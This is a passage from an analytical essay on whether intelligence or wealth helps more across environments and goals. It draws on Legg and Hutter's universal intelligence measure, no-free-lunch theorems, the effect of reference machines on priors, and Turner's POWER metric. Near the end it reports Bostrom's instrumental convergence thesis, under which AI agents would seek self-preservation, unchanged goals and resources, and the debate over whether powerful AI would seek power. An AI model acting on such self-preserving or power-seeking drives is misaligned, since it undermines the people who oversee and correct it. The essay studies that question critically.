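Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specializes in information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggested that some learning programs might score about as high as people. The formula covers a much wider range of situations than people ever meet, so a high score on it is not the same as success in human life.

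### Why the billion dollars makes no difference

Υ depends only on π, so an agent's bank balance is not an input to the formula. For the traveller who tries only the 90-euro hotel, E contains one environment in which she starts with 40 euros and another in which she starts with 100. Her policy has a value of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and Υ includes both values, whichever environment she is really in. Giving her 60 euros moves her from the first environment to the second, but it doesn't change π or either value. If she instead learns to look for cheaper rooms before giving up, her value in the first environment rises from 0 to 1, so Υ rises too.

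This is what the commenter on *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* meant by calling a billion dollars a "stateful property". Someone with the money can achieve many goals in one fixed environment. But Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does across many environments, and the commenter argued that reasoning ability is the only thing the agent brings to all of them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), raises the same problem with political power instead of money. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel attributes political power mostly to authority and trust. Donald Trump, for example, has power because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the government that gives him authority. In the formula,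 other people's beliefs and loyalties are part of the environment, as money is, so Stalin's policy would have the same Υ if he had remained an unknown clerk. The formula does count any talent for gaining office or making money, because that talent is part of the policy.

A policy can also contain wealth in the form of information. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account has a policy that makes him rich wherever that account exists. In his own town, the password may help him more than any amount of cleverness. But E also contains environments that are identical except for the password. If the password is 40 random binary digits, there are about a trillion such environments, and the idiot's password works in only one of them. That environment has about a trillionth of their combined weight, so the password adds almost nothing to Υ.

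### Strength, charisma and the body

MichaelA thought the commenter's reply could mean either that only intelligence helps in all environments, or that intelligence belongs to the agent while wealth belongs to the environment. He objected to the second reading because strength and charisma also seem to belong to the agent. One could count them as part of the environment, he wrote, but it is not obvious why they would belong there more than intelligence does. In humans, all three are ultimately physical features of the body.

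The commenter confirmed the second reading and answered that the formula evaluates learning algorithms. An algorithm can have social skills, either built in or learned, but it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically strong. This suggests dividing MichaelA's examples by what the traveller would keep if her policy controlled a different body. She would still know how to tell a joke or lift a heavy suitcase without hurting her back, but she would lose her muscles and her attractive face. So charisma is partly policy and partly state, while strength is almost entirely state.

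This distinction holds even though brains are physical. A computer program also needs a physical chip, and we can still distinguish the program from the printer it controls. But the distinction depends on a particular way of modelling the agent. MichaelA had been responding to Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), a survey of about 70 definitions, which gives the sentence without the formal model. Other definitions have the same gap. For example, Marvin Minsky's is "the ability to solve hard problems", and a rich person can also solve hard problems by hiring experts. MichaelA didn't consider this a very important oversight, because people already have a good idea of what "intelligence" means.

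A more serious difficulty is that people are *embedded* in their environments, or part of the world they act on. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment can send π bad observations and low rewards, but it cannot change π itself. A flowerpot that falls on the traveller's head, however, may damage her ability to reason, and so can hunger and fever. She also can't bring her intelligence into every environment, because at the bottom of the sea her brain would stop working within minutes. If an asset belongs to the agent only when the agent has it in every environment, human intelligence fails the test too, although in fewer places than money does.

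Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a measure for embedded agents in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their model, the environment runs the agent's program and can also modify it. They score an initial program of limited length by the expected utility of everything that happens after the environment starts running it. A program that reasons well but lets something erase it in the second round may therefore score badly. Money is still not part of the initial program, so it does not count directly toward the score. But the program's later intelligence depends on the state of the world, including whether it can obtain the memory and computing time it needs. A program that earns money and buys better hardware could then choose its actions better, so the agent and its resources are no longer cleanly separated after the first step.

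### Notebooks, coffee and rented computers

Even without flowerpots, it can be unclear where an agent ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, whereas a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga and is therefore part of his mind. The notebook qualifies, though not every book he consults would, because he always has it with him, can use it easily, and automatically trusts its contents.

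Suppose that in the game that rewards alternating, someone shows Legg and Hutter's basic learner a slip of paper with its previous action on it. The learner can now record which action is rewarded after seeing "up" and which after seeing "down", so it learns to alternate. In this game, the slip does the same job as the more advanced agent's longer memory. If we count only the learner as the agent, the slip has changed the environment and Υ stays the same. If we count the learner and a supply of such slips as a single agent, Υ rises. The formula can score either agent, but it doesn't determine which one we should score.

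Whether coffee counts as part of the traveller's policy or her environment depends on the period we consider. For a few hours after she drinks a cup, its effect is in her brain, so it is natural to count her alertness as part of her policy. Over a year, her alertness depends on whether she can keep buying coffee, so the supply looks more like part of her environment. The same is true of food and sleep, which nobody would call intelligence, even though people need them to keep reasoning well.

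Rented computing power poses the largest problem, because it lets people turn money into better decisions on a huge scale. Legg and Hutter reject definitions that limit an agent's resources, calling such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They would even accept an agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table, provided that it performed well. So if rented servers count as part of the agent, spending a billion dollars on them can increase its universal intelligence, and the formula does not subtract the cost. If the servers are part of the environment, the agent's requests to them are actions and their answers are observations, and the money again has no effect on Υ.

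Clark and Chalmers's criteria don't clearly exclude wealth from the mind. A person may always have access to a rented computer, use it easily and trust its answers. Clark and Chalmers even suggest that a secretary or accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance. A rich person can afford more such helpers than a poor one, so on this view part of a fortune could become part of its owner's mind.

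A fair comparison has to fix the boundary between agent and environment in advance and use the same one for every asset. One could count as part of the agent only what it can take into every environment on the list. For Legg and Hutter's list, that is only the policy. But if the list consists of European cities today, the agent can take a notebook and a bank card to all of them. What counts as part of the agent therefore depends on which environments are on the list, and if the list is short enough, it may include money.

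### What the formula leaves open

The commenter's reply settles the original objection, since the formal measure excludes wealth by construction and ranks agents only by intelligence. For the same reason, the measure provides no evidence that intelligence is more widely useful than wealth.

The formula doesn't imply that intelligence always helps, either. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does, so a better policy gains nothing. They also describe a man who lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, and an intelligent player soon notices this. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says "yes". A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence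 means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, which may still turn out badly. So intelligence doesn't dominate, in the sense used in the four measures, even on their list.

To compare average gains, we would also need to calculate what money adds by comparing the same policy's value with and without the money. Most simple environments contain nothing like money, but many have better and worse starting states. In the slide game, for example, an agent could start at the top instead of the bottom, much as a person might start life with an inheritance. Turner's POWER, mentioned above only as a way of ranking options, scores states directly.

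Suppose the agent always rests when it is at the bottom. If it starts there, its total reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. If it starts at the top, it slides down in the first round and then rests, for a total of about 0.53. An agent that starts at the bottom but looks ahead keeps climbing and sliding, for a total of 1/3. Starting at the top adds about 0.47 to the total, while looking ahead adds about 0.27.

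This result depends on how fast the rewards shrink. If sliding always gives a reward of 1 and resting always gives 1/16, then over ten rounds the better start adds about 0.9 to the total reward and looking ahead adds about 4.4. The inheritance helps only once, while the agent that looks ahead can slide every second round.

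## Which environments to count, and with what weight

Whether ability or money helps more across many environments also depends on which environments we count and how much weight we give each. "A wide range of environments" could mean every conceivable environment with equal weight, every computable one with more weight for the simple ones, or only those that people encounter. We can also refuse to assign weights. How money and ability compare differs greatly across these options.

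### Equal weights for every possibility

Suppose the traveller's town has three guesthouses, A, B and C, and each is either full (0) or has a free room (1). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible towns, which we assume are equally likely. She can't phone ahead, so she takes a taxi to one guesthouse after another. The last two columns give the number of rides she needs to find a room on each route.

| A | B | C | Rides needed, route A, B, C | Rides needed, route C, B, A |
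|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never finds one | never finds one |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ row by row, but both contain four 1s, two 2s, one 3 and one failure. Whichever route she takes, she finds a room in 4 of the 8 towns within one ride, in 6 within two and in 7 within three. The best value she has found therefore averages 1/2 after one ride, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three.

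With these weights, cleverness about where to look doesn't help her, even if she adapts her route to what she finds. If A is full, four towns remain possible. B has a room in two of them, and so does C, so she has learned nothing about where to go next and might as well toss a coin. More money does help. If each ride costs 10 euros, a second 10 euros raises her chance of a room from 1/2 to 3/4, and a third raises it to 7/8.

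Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for any finite number of candidates and values. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem compactly. Let *f* be a function that gives each candidate its value, and let *Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*) be the series of values that search method *a* finds in its first *m* trials. Let *c* be any rule that turns such a series into a score, such as taking the highest value. Then for any two methods *a* and *b*, any *m* and any score *k*,

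number of functions with *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*)) = *k* equals number of functions with *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *b*)) = *k*

where both counts run over all possible functions. Every method gets each score equally often, so all methods have the same average. One consequence is that a method that always moves towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

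The theorem compares methods by their number of *distinct* trials. A traveller who forgets where she has been and picks a guesthouse at random each time has only a 2/3 chance of finding a room within two rides, compared with 3/4 for someone who never repeats a visit. So memory, a small ability, is useful even here. Beyond that, only the number of trials and the number of good candidates matter. If *n* out of *N* candidates are good, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of trials until the first success as (*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1). In a city with 99 guesthouses, four of which have rooms, the average is 20 taxi rides.

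Money's advantage in this example depends on counting only the best find, though, so that an extra ride cannot hurt. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar theorem for agents that collect rewards round by round, as in Legg and Hutter's model. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if rewards are 0 or 1.

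Hibbard's reasoning also applies to other starting states, as long as the run from there is long enough. A gift of money moves its owner to another state, so it brings no gain on average either. Banknotes are valuable only where people accept them, and a list of all possible environments also includes ones that punish anyone who holds banknotes. If every environment gets equal weight, money helps more than ability in a search where the agent keeps the best thing it finds. When every reward counts, neither helps on average.

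### Towns with a pattern

Wolpert himself doesn't recommend equal weights. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes them as a tool for proving things about other weights. What he considers important is the formula behind the theorem. If *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting function *f*, then

probability that method *a* scores *k* = Σ *P*(*f*) × *D*(*f*, *a*), over all functions *f*

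where *D*(*f*, *a*) is 1 if *a* scores *k* on *f* and 0 if it doesn't. *P* describes only the world and *D* describes only the method, so success depends on how well the two fit together.

Suppose guesthouses fill up from the station outwards, with A the nearest and C the farthest. Only four of the eight towns are now possible: all full, only C free, B and C free, or all free. If these are equally likely, a traveller who starts at C has a 3/4 chance of finding a room on her first ride. If she starts at A, her chance is 1/4 with one ride, 1/2 with two and 3/4 with three. Working out that she should start at C therefore helps her as much as two more fares would if she can afford only one ride, but it doesn't improve her chance of finding a room if she can afford three.

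In a town that fills from the outskirts inwards, the same traveller would have only a 1/4 chance on her first ride. So anyone who defends a method by pointing out that the real world has patterns must also show, as Wolpert insists, that the method exploits those patterns.

Igel and Toussaint state that the theorem applies to a shorter list of equally likely functions exactly when the list is *closed under permutation*, which means that every shuffle of a listed function's values gives another function on the list. The list "exactly one of the three guesthouses has a room" is closed, so the order of search still makes no difference. The list for the town that fills outwards isn't closed, because it includes "only C is free" but not "only B is free". With unequal weights, the theorem holds exactly when functions that have the same values in a different arrangement have the same weight.

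Few lists meet this condition. With three guesthouses, 15 of the 255 possible lists do, and with ten guesthouses, 2,047 out of about 10^308. A randomly chosen list is not a good model of the world, so Igel and Toussaint also looked at realistic restrictions. If candidates have neighbours, and the values of neighbours can't differ by the largest possible amount, the list is not closed. Most practical problems probably have some such restriction. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) recommends first checking whether the problems of interest include all possible functions. If they don't, the original theorem doesn't apply, and ability may be useful.

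Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of methods for predicting new data. Both test the methods on data that the methods haven't used. The first scientist then picks the most accurate method, and the second picks the least accurate. Over all possible worlds, the second scientist wins as often as the first, if we weight each win by its size. Yet everyone would prefer the first. Wolpert concludes that scientists share an assumption about which worlds are likely, and that nobody has managed to write it down.

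### More weight for simple environments

Legg and Hutter's weights are one attempt to write down such an assumption. Suppose a machine pays a player for correctly guessing whether its light will be red or green, and the light has been red 19 times. If every sequence of 20 colours has the same weight, red and green are equally likely next, and the first 19 colours don't help the player guess. Now suppose that the shortest program for "always red" is 10 bits long, and the shortest program for "red 19 times, then green" is 16 bits long, because it has to specify the number 19. The first sequence then has 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the second. If we ignore all other programs, a player who guesses red has a 64/65 chance of being right, or about 98%.

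Giving simpler environments more weight favors agents that can learn, because short programs tend to produce patterns that continue. It also seems to favor ability over money, because a program that describes shops, banks and people who want to be paid is presumably very long. Environments where money works therefore get hardly any weight, whereas patterns occur in a large share of the simple ones.

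Hibbard doubted that Occam's razor supports these weights. The razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the programs in Legg and Hutter's measure are the questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so one could argue that they should count more. But there are infinitely many programs, so weights with a finite total must approach zero as programs get longer. For the same reason, a finite number of environments determines almost all of any agent's score. Wolpert objects more generally that work using program length to try to refute his theorem assumes one particular set of weights and shows that some methods do better under it, which he never denied.

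### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the reference machine. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translation program. Legg and Hutter took this as a reason to pick one machine and use it, although they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare. But a constant of only 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

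Hibbard showed how badly the choice of machine can distort the weights. He takes any environment, here called the favourite, and builds a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces it. A program that starts with between one and *n* zeros followed by a 1 never finishes. If a program starts with *n* + 1 zeros, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The favourite then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 2^(−*n*). With *n* = 10, that is less than a thousandth, so an agent's universal intelligence is practically half its score in the favourite.

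We can use the same weights to compare ability and money. If the environment with the most weight is the city from the four-environment example, money's average gain is about 0.3 and ability's is about 0.05. In that city, 1,000 euros added 0.6 and better reasoning added 0.1. If the island has the most weight instead, money's average gain is about 0 and ability's is still about 0.05. Both weightings are simplicity weights in the formal sense.

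Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, carried this much further, using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. Their first construction is for agents with a finite lifetime, so rewards after round *m* don't count. They start with an ordinary machine and require every program to begin with *m* extra binary digits, one for each of the agent's first *m* actions. When a digit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the agent's action. All patterns of digits have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average and every policy gets the same score. This repeats the no-free-lunch result, even though the weights nominally favour simplicity.

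A better starting position can still help on such a machine. In the slide game, scrambled actions amount to random ones, so looking ahead is useless. But over a long lifetime, a player who acts at random gets a total of about 0.61 with the "inheritance" of starting at the top of the slide, compared with about 0.23 from the bottom.

The second construction can make an agent follow any policy that a computer could carry out. Leike and Hutter assign half the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. They assign a much smaller weight, ε/2, to the normal mixture of environments. If ε is 0.01, an agent that believes these weights expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never learns that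 it would not have been punished. Leike and Hutter call these weights a *dogmatic prior*.

Changing the machine harms prediction less than it harms action. A sequence predictor sees every outcome and corrects its mistakes, so a strange machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes.

From the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter derive three results about intelligence scores. They hold for any positive ε, however small.

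| Fixed first | Chosen afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine that defines the score | The machine used to build AIXI | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| A particular AIXI | The machine that defines the score | That AIXI scores at most ε, while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε |
| Any computable policy, such as doing nothing | The machine that defines the score | That policy scores within ε of the highest possible score |

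AIXI is still the most intelligent agent when the same machine defines both its beliefs and the score. But Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" as long as nobody has a good reason to choose one machine over another.

Asking which policy dominates can't replace choosing weights, because Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. If two policies choose different actions after the same history, some computable environment produces that history and then gives full reward forever for one choice and nothing for the other, and another does the reverse. So for any improvement in reasoning that changes what an agent does, there is a computable environment in which the agent would have been better off without it.

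### Natural machines and random programs

Rejecting these machines as absurd and using a natural one instead requires saying what makes a machine natural, which is difficult. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how likely machines are to simulate one another, given the lengths of their translation programs. He looked for a distribution over machines that would stay the same as machines simulated one another, but none exists.

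One could instead require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This excludes the scrambling machine for long lifetimes, because translating from the standard machine takes *m* bits. With a limit of 20 bits, it could scramble at most 20 rounds. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. For ε = 0.001, translating from the standard machine takes at most 10 bits. The length in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the dogma is, and "do nothing" is not complicated. Leike and Hutter add that somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

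Hibbard proposed counting only environments written in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the list finite, which makes it possible to give long programs more weight than short ones. He also wanted actions and observations to be numbers, because people predict the physical world partly by noticing that a situation is close to one they have seen before.

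Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested whether a simple machine gives sensible results in practice. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth for random numbers. They generated programs at random and treated each as an environment. This also sets the weights, since a long program is less likely to come up than a short one. It avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity, although it counts every program that produces an environment instead of only the shortest. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they reversed the sign in half the programs so that random play would average zero.

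Legg and Veness ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as they had expected. Random play came last, followed by an agent that recorded only the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action after each observation, did better. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead, scored highest. The results were similar when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of its observations and rewards.

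This suggests that Leike and Hutter's worst cases don't arise with every machine. But small changes to BF are a weak test, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. All their agents were also general learning programs, so the test could show that better learners score higher, but not how learning compares with wealth.

In Legg and Veness's tests, MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs, so its ranking depended on how much time it had. Its score also rose consistently when they let it run more simulations before each action. Money can buy both time and computing power, so a richer owner could get a higher score even in random programs, which have no shops or banks.

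### Weights from the actual world

A natural choice of machine might be one that resembles our world. Legg and Veness thought such a machine would make the measure a simulated version of reality, where each challenge came up as often as it does in life. They chose BF because a realistic machine is far harder to build, but this made the test environments less like our world. The very short random programs were dull, and many of those with around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

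People may not do well in environments with random structure. Legg and Veness describe experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in small artificial environments with three, six or nine randomly connected states. Human players did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, human intelligence may help a lot on average in the situations people usually meet, but only modestly elsewhere.

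In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to design a test for any being, including animals, robots and extraterrestrials, and one that an examiner could stop at any time. Instead of copying the human world, they required environments in which random behaviour scores zero on average and the agent's actions never permanently lose their influence on its rewards. The second condition excludes the sealed cell, in which no asset gains the agent anything, and the eternal punishment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. It still allows a punishment in which actions make only a minute difference.

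The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted the weights to come from reality. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he kept the weighted sum but left the weights open:

Σ ν(μ) × γ(*g*, μ) × V(π, μ, *g*), over all environments μ and goals *g*

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of a goal within it, and V is how well agent π achieves the goal there. (Goertzel's full formula also sums over periods of time.) An agent could therefore be very intelligent relative to life on Earth and stupid relative to all computable environments. His second version also accounts for the computing power the agent uses, so an owner can't raise its score just by renting more servers.

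In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes a related proposal that a test should state its scope openly and, for now, cover the range of tasks humans can handle. He illustrates how specialized human ability is with a puzzle about connecting dots on a page. People are very good at finding a short route through all the dots, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule.

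Chollet also argues that a high score at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. For a fair comparison with people, he would let test items depend only on knowledge humans have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

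This deliberately removes resources from the score, as Legg and Hutter's formula did through its structure. That gives a better measure of ability, but comparing intelligence with money requires putting the resources back and seeing how much they add. Goertzel's environment weights are more useful for this comparison because they can be applied to both intelligence and wealth.

They don't settle the matter, because "the actual world" can mean several things. People have used coins for about 2,600 years, which is less than 1% of our species' roughly 300,000 years. If every year of human history counts equally, money helps in very few of the situations on the list. If every human life counts equally, the share of situations where money helps is many times larger, because far more people have lived in recent centuries. If only the present counts, nearly everyone on the list uses money.

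In the four-environment example, money had the higher average when the city and the village together had more than about 22% of the weight. Their weight would easily exceed that for a traveller in Europe today, but not for someone living 50,000 years ago, who would have had nothing to buy with money.

How often a situation comes up also depends on the person. Rich people seldom have to look for a cheap bed at ten in the evening, and people who reason well may avoid some emergencies. If we weight situations by how often a rich person meets them, we miss many of the situations where money would have helped most. When we compare agents with and without an asset, it makes more sense to count the situations that the agent without it meets.

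### Choosing a list without weights

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the econometricians Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to weighting environments by simplicity at all. They welcome Legg and Hutter's idea of judging decisions across many environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. The two exist side by side in nature, as when elementary particles make up planets and galaxies. They accept that simplicity can have a clear meaning for algorithms, which can be compared by how much computing they require, but a reason to use simple methods doesn't show that the world is simple.

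Dominitz and Manski start from a list of possible environments and the actions available to an agent. The agent should first discard dominated actions. To choose among the rest, it can weight the environments, as Legg and Hutter do, or choose the action with the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret. They don't regard any of these rules as more intelligent than the others, though Manski has argued elsewhere for the regret rule.

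The two rules that don't use weights, worst case and maximum regret, can't rank anything if the list includes all computable environments, so both need a shorter list. The full list includes an environment that never gives any reward, so every policy has a worst case of 0. For each fixed policy, it also includes an environment that gives the full reward for any first action except the one that policy takes, so every fixed policy has a maximum regret of 1.

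Dominitz and Manski locate intelligence in the choice of that list. An agent can make it too short by ruling out things that may well happen, which Manski calls "incredible certitude", or too long by ignoring what it credibly knows. In the four-environment example, if a traveller is certain that she will only ever face the city and the village, 1,000 euros dominates better reasoning. If she adds the exam and the island, neither dominates. The first conclusion is justified only if she has good grounds for leaving those two out. Dominitz and Manski admit that terms like "credible" and "realistic" are vague, so their account doesn't settle which environments belong on the list. They also need assumptions, because nobody can infer anything about new situations from old ones without assuming some connection between the two.

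What they offer is a way of working with weak assumptions, which Manski developed for surveys with missing answers. If we know the average answer of those who replied, and answers lie between 0 and 1, then the average for everyone lies between

(average of those who replied) × (share who replied)

and that number plus the share who didn't reply.

The same method also works for the weights of environments. Suppose researchers ask a random sample of people which of the four situations they were last in. If 60% reply and half of them name the city or the village, the true share is between 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and 30% + 40% = 70%, depending on how the other 40% would have answered. If the city and the village are equally common, even a 30% share gives money the higher average gain.

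If only a fifth of those who replied had named the city or the village, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, and we couldn't tell from the survey which asset has the higher average gain. Researchers often assume that people who don't reply resemble those who do, but that is doubtful here because people stranded on an island are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. The assumption would give a share of 20% and put ability narrowly ahead, with an average gain of 0.1 against 0.09 for money.

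## Which goals to count

We can also hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. The traveller is on the same platform, but she might want a bed, a long walk by the river, company or solitude. We can then count how many of these goals money would help with and how many better reasoning would. Philosophers listed things that help with almost any goal long before anyone wrote formulas for them.

### Goods for any plan of life

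The political philosopher John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, their talents or what they wanted from life. Because they couldn't pursue aims they didn't know, Rawls thought they would try to secure *primary goods*, which are normally useful whatever a person's plan of life. His social primary goods include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and his natural ones include health, intelligence and imagination. The list doesn't rank wealth against intelligence. Rawls separated the two kinds because institutions distribute wealth directly but influence intelligence only indirectly.

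A monk who has vowed to live in poverty seems to be a counterexample to the claim that wealth is useful for any goal. Rawls answered that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. His answer works as long as refusing has no downside. Intelligence is harder to refuse, since someone who has realized that a comforting belief is false can't simply decide to believe it again.

Rawls originally held that these goods matter because they are useful for any plan. After criticism of the first edition, he changed this account, and in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) they matter because people need them as free and equal citizens. The original account is the relevant one here, since the revised one is about citizenship.

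The economist Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, because their health, climate, work and body size differ. Suppose a second traveller uses a wheelchair. She can't stay at the guesthouse because it has stairs, and the hotel costs 90 euros plus 20 for a suitable taxi. The 60-euro gift that was enough for the first traveller brings her original 40 euros to only 100, so she still can't get a bed. Sen proposed comparing people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do, such as move about, eat properly and take part in the life of their community. On this view, how useful money is depends on who has it, so a list of goods can't settle the question alone.

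### Bostrom's list, and the difference between having and pursuing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea beyond people. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he supposed that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, such as calculating digits of π or making paperclips. His *instrumental convergence* thesis is that some things would still raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists Bostrom's five examples, which again include both intelligence and wealth: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

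Bostrom allowed exceptions for both intelligence and resources. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence. Thinking better can also take more time and effort than it is worth, and some goals, such as enjoying a detective novel, require ignorance. The value of resources depends on the available technology, so a field full of uranium ore was of little use to a medieval farmer. Money can pay for expert advisers, whereas being clever doesn't make ore useful until someone has developed the technology.

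Bostrom's thesis claims both that certain things would help agents achieve their goals and that agents would pursue those things. Thorstad (2026) separates these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow thinks a billion dollars might help him, but he isn't likely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent may want power without wanting it strongly, just as a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors.

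Only the claim that an asset helps agents matters for comparing assets, because a gain is the difference between how well an agent does with an asset and without it. Much of the debate is about whether agents would pursue an asset, because its participants want to know whether powerful AI systems would be dangerous. Money could still be useful to agents that wouldn't pursue it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two accounts it examines supports them. Here, an asset promotes a goal if it produces a positive gain.

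### A number for usefulness across goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea that "money is power" into a formula. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a reward. We draw a goal at random from some distribution, and the agent, starting in state *s*, then pursues that goal as well as anyone could. As before, a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Let V\*(*s*, *R*) be the highest total that the agent can expect. Then

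POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of (V\*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*))

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The remaining rounds have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ ÷ (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) ÷ γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

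Suppose the agent can move to any of *n* end states in one step and stay there for good. Each end state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent picks the end state with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average of the highest of *n* such numbers. The chance that one number is below *x* is *x*, so the chance that all *n* are below *x* is *x*^*n*. The average of the highest works out at 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or

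POWER = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

| End states within reach | POWER | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 10/11 | about 0.009 |
| 100 | 100/101 | about 0.0001 |

An option counts for less if the agent can't stay there. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay put or visit a second state, but must come back after each visit. When later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones, the first state's POWER is 7/12, or about 0.58. That is more than the 1/2 it would have if the agent could only stay put, but less than the 2/3 it would have if the agent could stay in either state.

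With 40 euros, the traveller can spend the night on the bench or in the guesthouse, so her POWER is 2/3. With 100 euros, she can also choose the hotel, and her POWER rises to 3/4. A fortune that increases someone's possible outcomes from a thousand to a million raises their POWER by less than 0.001. Yet for 99.9% of random goals, the best outcome is one they couldn't reach before. Of the four measures of usefulness, the fortune's coverage above zero is therefore almost complete, while its average gain is tiny.

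Neither universal intelligence nor POWER can show whether money or intelligence helps with more goals, because each leaves out one of the two. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence scores an agent without regard to its actual state, including how much money it has. POWER scores a state on the assumption that the agent in it makes optimal decisions, so differences in intelligence don't affect the score. Turner and colleagues also define a version for agents that don't always decide optimally.

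### What "most goals" means

Assigning random rewards between 0 and 1 is only one way to draw goals. Turner and colleagues also wanted results that hold for most goals and don't depend on a chosen distribution, so they counted the ways of shuffling a goal's rewards.

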